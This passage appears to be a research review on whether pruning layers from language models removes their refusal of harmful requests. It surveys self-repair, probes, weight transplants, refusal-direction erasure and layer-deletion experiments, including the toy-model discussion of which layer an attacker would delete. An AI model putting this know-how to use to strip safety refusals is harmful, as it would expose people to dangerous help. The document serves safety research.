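Counting paths can't show which layers matter, though. Deleting any layer removes half the paths, but in language models deleting the first layer is catastrophic and deleting a middle one usually isn't. The paths also aren't separate calculations. Each layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything that reaches it, so its output doesn't split into one piece per path.

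Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the idea also applies to language models, and that training forms many shallow subnetworks whose separate predictions of the next token are in effect combined. They found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia and suspect two reasons. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, and each GPT-2 layer holds a smaller share of the model.

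### Layers that do similar work

The committee comparison assumes that the members do roughly the same job. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* by measuring how far each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The deeper models therefore seem to spread the same work over more layers. If the extra layers carried out new, more abstract steps, we would expect the earlier layers to behave much as they do in a shallower model.

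The effect of depth on prediction error supports the same conclusion. If $L$ layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as $1/L$. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla models and found that this part shrank as $1/L^{1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

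Chen and colleagues instead treat each layer as one step along a smooth curve, an idea that motivated their damped loops. On a smooth curve, consecutive steps point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found little correlation between neighboring layers' updates. Their toy networks also suggest that loss would shrink as $1/L^3$ if fully trained layers worked this way. They concede that they can't rule out other mechanisms. Either picture would explain why one middle layer is dispensable, since it makes either one of many contributions or one short step.

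Even if most layers average out each other's errors, they may do different jobs. Liu and colleagues think layers may form groups with different functions, and illustrate this with Pythia-12B completing a sentence about the location of the Space Needle. One group retrieves information about the landmark, and a later group extracts "Seattle". If so, layers would compensate only for errors within their own group. If only two layers handled refusal, refusal would have almost no redundancy, even in an 80-layer model.

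### Why deep layers change the vector so little

Before attention or the MLP reads the residual stream, most modern models rescale a copy of it to a standard size. This is layer normalization (LN), and the arrangement is called pre-norm. For a whole layer, in simplified form:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original, which keeps growing. If each layer added an independent correction of length 1, the stream would have length 6 after 36 layers, and the next correction would be a sixth as long as the stream.

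Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why deep layers contribute so little. They look at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input:

$$\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}{\partial h_{\ell-1}}$$

The $I$ term passes the change on untouched. Normalization divides by the size of the stream, so the second term shrinks as the stream grows. A deep layer therefore comes close to copying its input. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed vectors and weights, and it gives this result only if the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth.

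The experimental evidence is stronger. Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and tested them on MMLU. Many layers beyond the 18th made little difference to the score when removed. BERT-Large, which normalizes after each addition (post-norm), showed the reverse on a reading test: deep layers mattered most and early ones least. Because BERT differs from the other models in many ways, the researchers also trained two small models that differed only in where they normalized, and found the same contrast. Both kinds of model have residual connections, so those connections alone don't determine which layers are dispensable.

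Later work supports the diagnosis more strongly than the proposed fix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that deeper pre-norm models use their layers less effectively. Sun, Song and colleagues proposed scaling down the normalized copy more at each successive layer, and reported lower training loss. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this scaling did not make later layers more useful in its tests.

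A small change to the whole residual stream vector can be a large change along one direction. If the vector has length 100 and a component of 2 along the refusal direction, a layer that adds 5 along that direction turns the vector by only about three degrees but more than triples the refusal component. A pruning method that scores layers by how much they turn the vector would rate this layer as redundant. MMLU wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't test refusal.

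### Compensation by later layers

Other parts of a model can also make up for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. For example, if an attention head adds 1 to the score of the right token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.3, then changes elsewhere in the model have restored 0.7.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They first calculated how much each attention or MLP part directly added to the score of the model's preferred token. Then they replaced that part's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers recompute. The score usually fell by less than the part's direct contribution, even though the replacement could also have disrupted later layers. In one example, replacing the attention output in layer 18 made attention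 in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so a model can develop self-repair even if no parts are dropped during training.

Self-repair is less dependable for any single prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes overshooting. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the final normalization. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining scores. This wouldn't restore a lost refusal, because it multiplies all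 the scores by the same factor, and a complying word that already scores higher than a refusing one would still do so.

The term "self-repair" may also suggest the wrong mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a part goes missing. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false, and varied the strength of the main internal signal for the verdict. Within the normal range, the contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

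$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed), "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is its fixed response to the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component acts as a counterweight, opposing the signal even in an intact model. Weakening the signal weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for a different task.

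If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a model can compensate for a lost refusal signal only if it has counterweights to that particular signal. None of these three studies tested refusal, so the 70% found for factual recall can't be used to estimate how much of a refusal would survive.

### A toy model with ten layers

An invented model shows how these mechanisms could affect refusal. Each of its ten layers adds 1 point to a task margin, and the model can do its ordinary work only if that margin is at least 5. It refuses harmful requests only if a separate refusal margin is at least 4. The refusal margin starts at 6 in all four cases, but the layers contribute to it differently in each.

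| Case | Deletion | Refusal margin (needs 4) | Task margin (needs 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two layers add 3 each to refusal | One refusal layer | 3 | 9 | Only refusal fails |
| (b) All ten layers add 0.6 each to refusal | Any four layers | 3.6 | 6 | Only refusal fails, after four deletions |
| (c) As in (a), but one refusal layer also carries 6 of the 10 task points | That layer | 3 | 4 | Both fail |
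| (d) As in (a), but later layers restore 1.5 points | One refusal layer | 4.5 | 9 | Both survive |

Cases (a) and (b) look identical on any test of ordinary ability, because each deletion lowers the task margin by one point in both, but they differ greatly in safety. Suppose an operator deletes three layers at random to save money, leaving a task margin of 7. In case (b), the model always keeps refusing, with a refusal margin of 4.2. In case (a), the operator has a 53% chance of deleting at least one refusal layer and accidentally ending refusal.

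Case (c) shows that overlap can protect refusal, but that the protection may be incomplete. Deleting the layer that carries 6 task points wrecks the model. But if the remaining nine layers share the other 4 task points equally, deleting the other refusal layer leaves the task margin at about 9.6 and refusal at 3. Anyone trying to remove refusal with little harm to the task would choose that layer. Overlap would protect refusal fully only if every set of deletions that ends refusal also ruined the task.

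In case (d), refusal survives one deletion if later layers restore at least 1 of the 3 lost points. If they restore 1.5 points for each refusal layer lost, deleting both still lowers the margin to 3 and leaves the task at 8. Compensation has doubled the number of layers someone must delete to remove refusal, but the model is still useful afterward.

Real models can concentrate a narrow judgment even more than case (a) does. In the true-or-false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of each model's judgment. Refusal may work differently, but a behavior doesn't necessarily depend on many layers just because the model has many.

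### Averages and rare inputs

A pruned model can still score well on average after losing refusal completely, because harmful requests may be only a tiny share of the prompts in a general test. If they are one in a thousand, the loss lowers the average score by just 0.1 percentage points.

Pruning sometimes concentrates its damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) summarizes work by Hooker and colleagues on image classifiers that kept their overall accuracy after pruning, with most of the losses falling on rare classes and unusual images. But *Input-Layer Starvation* also found that most of the damage in the small network-security models it studied came from an avoidable feature of the pruning method.

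Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, found a similar imbalance in text. They pruned individual weights, not layers, from BERT and an older kind of language network, training 30 versions of each setup. They then identified the inputs on which most pruned versions disagreed with most unpruned ones. Pruning lowered accuracy much more on these inputs than overall, even when it barely changed the average. The affected texts were generally longer and harder to read. Unlike in the image studies, they came from both common and rare categories.

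If pruning mainly harms performance on difficult inputs, it may weaken refusal of long, disguised harmful requests more than refusal of blunt ones, which are short and easy to recognize. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also found that pruning tends to lower performance more on demanding tasks. After losing 30% of its feed-forward capacity, GLM-4.7-Flash kept 94.4% of its original coverage (the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts) on an easier programming test, but only 59.2% on a harder one. Because refusals are rare, an average could miss a loss of refusal, but that isn't evidence that refusal is fragile.

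### Where addition breaks down

The toy model gives each layer a fixed number of points, but a real layer's contribution depends on its input. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the missing output, though removal is an extreme condition that never occurs in normal use.

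If one layer adds 3 points to refusal and the next layer responds by taking 1 away, deleting the first may lower refusal by only 2 points. Deleting the second could even strengthen refusal. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer almost completely cancels some parts of the previous layer's output and reinforces others, so we can't infer from the average amount of correction what happens along the refusal direction.

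Addition also fails when a layer matters only through its effect on later layers. In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect on the final scores, although replacing their outputs did a lot of damage. In the toy model, a layer that only helps to detect harm would seem safe to delete, even if the later refusal layers depended on it. The weights that safety training changes can also interact, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

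McGrath and colleagues show that, even at the final step, the scores are a sum of the layers' contributions only if the final normalization factor stays fixed. Deleting a layer usually changes that factor. The refusal margin also varies from prompt to prompt, so a deletion that leaves a blunt request well above the refusal threshold could push a borderline one below it.

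## Where in the network refusal is produced

In the ten-layer toy model, deleting one layer ended refusal when two layers produced it, but it took four deletions when all ten contributed. To find out which arrangement real chat models resemble, researchers have compared internal states, copied weights between models and erased signals from the residual stream. They have variously located refusal in the early layers, in a band near the middle, across the whole depth of the network and in about 3% of the weights. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the methods measure different things.

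| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation comparison | Measure, layer by layer, how far apart the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts are | The vectors differ at that depth |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier on the vectors at one layer | Information that separates the prompts is available there |
| Weight transplant | Copy some weights from a safety-trained model into a similar model that complies | Those weights are enough to produce some refusals |
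| Weight search | Look for weights that matter for refusal but little for other tasks | Refusal weakens without those weights |
| Direction test | Add or erase one direction in the residual stream | Refusal depends on that signal, whichever layers wrote it |

None of these methods takes out a whole layer, so none directly shows whether refusal would survive without it.

### A band in the middle, or the first few layers?

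*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) identifies a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of chat models as crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. It calls them safety layers. Its first evidence comes from comparing the vectors inside the model at each layer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats this comparison with random pairs of prompts, either two normal ones or one normal and one malicious. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity of the two prompts' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is the fraction inside Gromov and colleagues' distance formula. The two kinds of pair had similar averages in the lower layers. The averages separated quickly from the middle layers onward, and then the gap leveled off.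 The paper concludes that the lower layers can't identify malicious content.

Probes suggest that models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in their early layers, even without refusal training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers to make this distinction from each layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. They tested chat and base versions of five model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% within a few more layers. The classifiers did about as well on the base models, which have had no refusal training, as on the chat models.

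Both results can be right, because cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, while a probe can pick out one small part of it. Suppose all prompts share a large component with a squared length of 99, and one further coordinate is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The cosine similarity is then (99 + 1)/100 = 1 between two harmless prompts and (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98 between a harmful and a harmless one. That gap of 0.02 is easy to miss amid the ordinary variation between prompts, but a probe that reads the small coordinate would be right every time. On this account, harmful and harmless prompts become distinguishable within a few layers, and the difference grows large only in the middle layers.

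The probes alone don't establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that models learn ethical concepts before any safety training. The harmful prompts came from three published test sets, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a probe might score well by picking up differences in wording or topic. The researchers argue that near-chance accuracy before the first layer shows that their probes don't overfit. But a probe that relied on wording would also fail there, because attention hasn't yet brought information about the rest of the prompt into the last token's vector.

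### From recognizing harm to refusing

Refusal training seems mainly to change what the model does with this early information. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output step to vectors from intermediate layers to find the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the early layers gave meaningless tokens. From about the middle layers on, harmful prompts gave negative words or typical openings of a refusal, and normal prompts gave positive words. The last layers turned these into the first word of the reply. The base model showed no such pattern.

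Across seven chat models, those that gave more consistent tokens in the middle layers for different harmful prompts also complied less, both with jailbreaks (correlation −0.81) and with plain harmful requests (−0.52). Seven models is a small sample, and heavier safety training could produce both the consistency and the refusals. In a more direct test, interfering with the middle layers so that information from the early layers no longer led to negative words moved the model towards agreeing. Jailbreaks also seem to act in the middle layers. The probes could still tell jailbreak prompts from normal ones in the early layers, but the words that emerged in the middle layers became ambiguous.

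Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal, but across token positions in the prompt instead of across layers. They noticed that refusal depends heavily on the formatting tokens after the user's instruction, which suggests that refusal often forms there. Among the positions they examined, the model's internal representations grouped prompts by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction. A detector based on the signal at that token reached 75% accuracy in a Qwen2 model on harmful prompts disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

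Part of Zhao and colleagues' causal evidence is weaker than it looks. A shift along the refusal direction generally left the model's answer about harm at "No", as if it still judged the prompt harmless. But the test allowed only "No" or "Certainly", and "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the shift could have favored "No" for that reason alone. In a discussion with a reader, they accept that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. The shift along the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

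Researchers have begun to use the separation between harmfulness and refusal in training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it represents a request as harmful. It also reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong.

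A probe is a poor safety test for a model with missing layers, because the probe could still detect harmful prompts perfectly after the model had lost whatever turns detection into refusal.

### Copying refusal from one model to another

Transplant experiments locate refusal by observing a model's behavior instead of its internal vectors. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a more compliant model with the same architecture, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They did this with two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and the other based on Llama-3.1-8B with 32.

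For each of three test sets, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid's count therefore ranges from about 0, if the copied weights contribute nothing, to about 30, if they contribute everything. The researchers read all the answers themselves, which avoids the problems with automatic judges.

They compared attention weights with MLP weights, then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. The last column below shows the total number of refusals across those single-block tests.

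| Pair and test set | Attention weights only | All MLP weights | Single MLP blocks, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 25 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 47 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 |

The MLP weights always produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 prompts, which the researchers ran only on the Qwen pair, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights produced 8. Part of this gap may be due to the number of weights, since the Llama model has about four MLP weights for every attention weight and the Qwen model has about seven. Per weight, the Qwen model's attention weights produced more refusals than its MLP weights on two of the three small tests.

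The MLP weights also caused more over-refusal than the attention weights. On 100 harmless prompts, the Qwen hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33, compared with 2 for the hybrid with the attention weights. The researchers chose these prompts to reveal over-refusal, so 33% isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use.

Greedy searches identified the most important depth. Each starts with the partner model and adds the block that produces the most refusals, then keeps adding whichever block increases refusals most alongside those already added, until every block is in. All six searches, one for each pair and test set, chose layers 8–11 first. In both models these layers lie a little before the middle.

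Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but the margins were tiny. In four searches, they beat the next-best block by one refusal out of 30. In the other two, they tied with other blocks on refusals and won because the hybrid gave more safe answers that weren't refusals. In the three searches on the Llama pair, layers 8–11 alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, they again came first, with 13 refusals out of 100, but the next-best block had 11. The three searches on each pair also use the same weights, so they aren't independent confirmations. The experiments suggest that layers 8–11 are often slightly more useful than other blocks, but they don't show that refusal is located there.

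Results for larger pieces of the network are less consistent. In the Qwen pair, the first half of the layers produced 24 refusals on the 100-prompt test, and the second half produced 44. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three small tests, and the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. The two Llama models may also differ in more than safety training, because the safety-trained one started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been trained to follow instructions.

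Refusal in the Qwen model also often depended on the combination of its two halves. The researchers had chosen 100 prompts that the full safety-trained model refused. Each tested without the other, the two halves refused at most 68 of these prompts between them, so at least 32 refusals required both halves.

### More safety-trained weights can mean fewer refusals

In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals, so each block does not simply add its own share of refusal. On the Qwen pair with TwinPrompt, the count rose through 7, 11, 16, 17, 21 and 24, then fell to 19 with the last block. On the Llama pair with SGXSTest, adding the seventh of eight blocks lowered the count from 8 to 4.

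Some of these drops are probably noise. The models choose their words partly at random, and the larger test showed a drop only from 64 to 61. A greedy search also exaggerates its peaks, because at most steps it takes the highest of several noisy counts, but at the last step only one block is left to add, so it has no choice to make. Zong and colleagues conclude only that the blocks interact, and don't single out any block as harmful.

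The table above gives stronger evidence that blocks interact. On the Qwen pair with AdvBench, copying blocks one at a time produced 47 refusals in total, but copying them all at once produced only 27, so several blocks must have been able to make the model refuse the same prompts. On the Llama pair with TwinPrompt, the number instead rose from 3 in total for single blocks to 21 for all of them together, so most of those refusals needed several blocks at once.

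Deleting one block has little effect on refusal if any one of several blocks can produce it, but could end it if several are needed at once, even though no block looks important by itself. The two pairs differ in both architecture and safety training, so it's unclear which causes the different patterns.

### A few percent of the weights

Wei and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Zong and colleagues, tried to separate the parts of a model that support refusal from those that support general usefulness. The safety-critical parts made up around 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks (the separate directions in which a weight matrix acts). Removing them weakened refusal but left the model useful. The separation was clearer in MLP weights than in attention weights, which fits the transplant results.

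A small share of the weights can be spread across many layers. In a 32-layer model, each layer holds about 3% of the layer weights, so the safety-critical weights could in principle all lie in one layer, and deleting it would remove them all. If they instead made up 3% of every layer, deleting one layer would remove only one thirty-second of them. The 3% figure therefore supports the claim that refusal is easy to disable by changing selected weights, but not by dropping layers.

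### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studies which signal in the residual stream models rely on to refuse, rather than which weights produce refusal. It covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction from a model's internal states sharply reduced its refusal of harmful requests, and adding the direction made models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

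Removing the refusal direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. Llama-3-70B scored 90.8% on GSM8K without the direction and 91.2% with it, and MMLU scores barely changed in most models. However, scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models refuse to discuss.

This is the best evidence that a model can stop refusing and keep nearly everything else. It doesn't show that removing layers can do this, because the researchers erased the direction throughout the network. Their test would give the same result whether one layer wrote the whole signal or 30 layers each wrote a little of it.

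"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines which components write the refusal signal in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended less to the harmful instruction when a jailbreak suffix, a string of text, was added to the prompt. This need not conflict with the finding that MLP weights transfer more refusal than attention weights. Only attention can bring information from the instruction to the final tokens, so it has to be involved whichever weights the safety training changed. The partner models in the transplants already had working attention, which may have been moving the right information, with the new MLP weights changing what the model did with it.

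Some refusals also persist without the direction. The altered Llama 2-7B gave harmful help for 22.6% of the test requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and for 79.9% without it. Altered Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without a system prompt. The researchers suspect that the two families process system instructions differently, and that the wording of the guidelines explains only part of the gap.

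Later work questions whether refusal depends on a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions with positive weights also affects refusal, so infinitely many directions can affect it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained hate speech or requests for help with crimes, while others contained questions that lacked necessary details or asked for things a chatbot can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and a few were almost at right angles. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling error may have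 added to the differences.

Even so, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 sets together weakened every kind of refusal. A single direction therefore explains refusals of harmful requests fairly well, and the refusals it doesn't explain are mostly unrelated to safety.

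### Why a located layer may still be dispensable

A transplant tests whether a block is sufficient for some refusals, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs it. Let $R(S)$ be the number of refusals when the hybrid has the safety-trained weights of the blocks in a set $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all blocks. For a block $i$, the two quantities are

$$\text{alone}(i) = R(\{i\}) - R(\varnothing)$$

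$$\text{needed}(i) = R(N) - R(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where $\varnothing$ is the partner model with no copied weights and $N \setminus \{i\}$ is every block except $i$. If blocks contributed independently, the two would be equal.

For the block added last, the greedy searches by Zong and colleagues give both the number of refusals it produced alone and the change in the count when it joined the others. These two numbers can differ widely. In the Llama pair, the searches on TwinPrompt and AdvBench added the same block last. It had produced no refusals alone on either test, but adding it to the other seven raised the count from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt and from 12 to 17 on AdvBench. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, the last block had produced 2 refusals alone, and adding it to the others lowered the count by 5. These figures are rough because each test had 30 prompts, but they show that a block's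 solo result can poorly predict what happens without it.

The same experiments don't show whether refusal needs layers 8–11. Every search added them first, so the researchers never tested a hybrid that had every block except these.

Deleting a layer also removes more than undoing its safety training would. Transplanting layers between two models can reveal only differences between them. If Zhou and colleagues are right that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, both models can do this, and a transplant won't identify the layers responsible. Deleting those layers could still end refusal, because later layers would no longer receive the information that a prompt is harmful.

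Probes can also overstate a layer's role in refusal. A probe can read an early harmfulness signal at every later layer, including layers that do nothing with it, unless some layer cancels the signal. Similarly, a large gap in cosine similarity at one layer may have been produced by earlier layers. Even an attention head that writes strongly to the refusal direction might be dispensable if later layers compensate for its loss, as they partly do in factual recall.

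The layers that produce refusal may also vary with the request. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that safeguards at different layers of Llama 2-13B-Chat affected different harmful requests. Deleting layers could therefore end refusal for one kind of request while barely changing the average refusal rate.

These methods most often point to depths near the middle of the network, where most models can lose a layer without much harm to their multiple-choice scores. This makes one part of the original argument more plausible. But some middle layers are essential for arithmetic, so cutting a middle layer might remove refusal, mathematical ability, both or neither, depending on the layer.

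## What deleting layers does to refusal in ordinary transformers

The argument that deleting layers easily removes safety behavior requires a single shortened model that has stopped refusing harmful requests but can still answer them competently. A few studies have deleted layers from chat models and then tested refusal, and their results seem to conflict. In one, four models began answering harmful requests after the researchers deleted certain layers, mostly early ones. In another, two small models lost much of their mathematical ability but seemed to keep refusing harmful requests.

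### Searching for a deletion that ends refusal

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B on 100 harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set. They deleted runs of consecutive layers, up to half the model at a time, and used GPT-4 to evaluate the answers. The share of harmful answers to the same prompts rose sharply in all four models. The deletions that produced harmful answers most often included early layers and hardly ever included later ones.

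This is the most direct evidence that deleting layers can end refusal. It also fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that probes can detect harmful prompts within the first few layers, since deleting layers there could keep that signal from reaching later ones.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. For each prompt, Zhao, Li and colleagues tried different deletions and stopped if one produced a harmful answer. In a 32-layer model, they could have deleted any of nearly 400 runs of layers. If each deletion had a 1-in-500 chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the search would succeed for about half the prompts, even though each shortened model would comply with only one prompt in 500. The real chances are surely not independent, but the reported rise could still mean that at least one deletion worked for each of many prompts, not that any one shortened model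 complied with most of them. The paper also shows the rise only in a chart, without exact figures.

The search may also exaggerate the role of early layers. When deleting a run of consecutive layers produced a harmful answer, every layer in that run counted as a candidate safety layer, even if only one mattered. The search also began near the bottom of the stack. If it moved upward and stopped at the first success, early layers had more chances to be counted.

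Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B had little refusal training to lose. Without any defense, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 64.8% of plain harmful prompts. The researchers therefore added a message telling these two models to be helpful, respectful and honest, so that they would refuse. Deleting layers might have stopped them from following this message without affecting any trained refusal. That is less likely for Llama2-7B, which complied with none of the plain harmful prompts before the deletions.

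The biggest omission is a test of the shortened models' other abilities. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that some early layers are also crucial for understanding the prompt, but their main results include no scores for the shortened models on mathematics, knowledge or ordinary conversation. GPT-4 rejected some of the nonsensical answers, so the successes were probably not all gibberish, but a model could write one harmful paragraph and still be useless for most purposes.

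### A control experiment with the opposite result

Azizi and colleagues tested both refusal and ability. They mainly studied recurrent-depth models, but as a control they removed layers from two ordinary 28-layer transformers, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They didn't retrain the models, and they don't say which layers they removed. They tested each cut on 260 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 120 GSM8K problems. The refusal and compliance figures below cover only answers that passed their filter for broken text.

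| Model | Layers removed | Answers to harmful prompts that passed | GSM8K | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 99.6% | 73.3% | 80.3% | 5.3% | 0.750 | 8.9% |
| | 1 | 98.1% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 0.731 | 9.8% |
| | 2 | 35.0% | 45.8% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 0.670 | 14.3% |
| | 4 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 56.8% | 12.5% | 0.443 | 27.0% |
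| | 6 | 7.7% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 21.4% | 0.636 | 15.0% |
| | 8 | 22.7% | 0.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% | −0.028 | 5.1% |
| | 10 | 44.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.5% | 0.015 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 100% | 66.7% | 98.5% | 44.5% | 0.540 | 0.4% |
| | 1 | 72.3% | 34.2% | 97.9% | 54.2% | 0.437 | 0.5% |
| | 2 | 44.2% | 14.2% | 96.5% | 57.1% | 0.394 | 0.9% |
| | 4 | 34.6% | 2.5% | 97.8% | 62.5% | 0.353 | 1.1% |
| | 6 | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 88.5% | 0.115 | 0.0% |
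| | 8 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| | 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – | – | – |

After losing two layers, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89.4% of its refusal gap but only 62.5% of its GSM8K accuracy, a difference of 26.9 percentage points (95% interval 7.5 to 46.8). Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar difference of 29.7 points after losing one layer. Azizi and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers lose refusal last, whereas recurrent-depth models lose it first.

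That conclusion depends on how broken answers are counted. The GSM8K score covers all 120 problems, so a broken answer counts as wrong, but the refusal gap leaves broken answers out. After the two-layer cut, only 91 of Qwen3-1.7B's 260 answers to harmful prompts passed the filter, and about 61 of those were refusals. The intact model gave about 208 readable refusals. Over all 260 prompts, readable refusals fell from 80% to 23%, a much steeper drop than the one in mathematics.

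The one-layer cut allows a fairer comparison because 98.1% of the answers passed. Qwen3-1.7B kept 97.5% of its refusal gap and 86.4% of its GSM8K accuracy, but the interval for the difference runs from −7.4 to 28.6 points, so the two losses could be equal. The experiment shows only that removing one layer did not make refusal collapse before GSM8K accuracy.

The gap also understates how much refusal was lost in the two-layer cut, because it subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones, and both fell. Among the readable answers, refusal fell by 13 points on harmful prompts and by 5 points on harmless ones. Harmful compliance rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, but the number of compliant answers fell from about 23 in the intact model to only about 13.

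The model's lost refusals mostly became broken text rather than harmful help. Over all 260 answers, including broken ones, the judge marked 8.8% as harmful help before the two-layer cut and 7.3% after it. Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly ever complied at any depth, and its gap shrank mainly because it refused more and more harmless prompts. For the argument to hold, a cut would have to leave a model that still follows instructions but no longer refuses, and no cut did this in either model.

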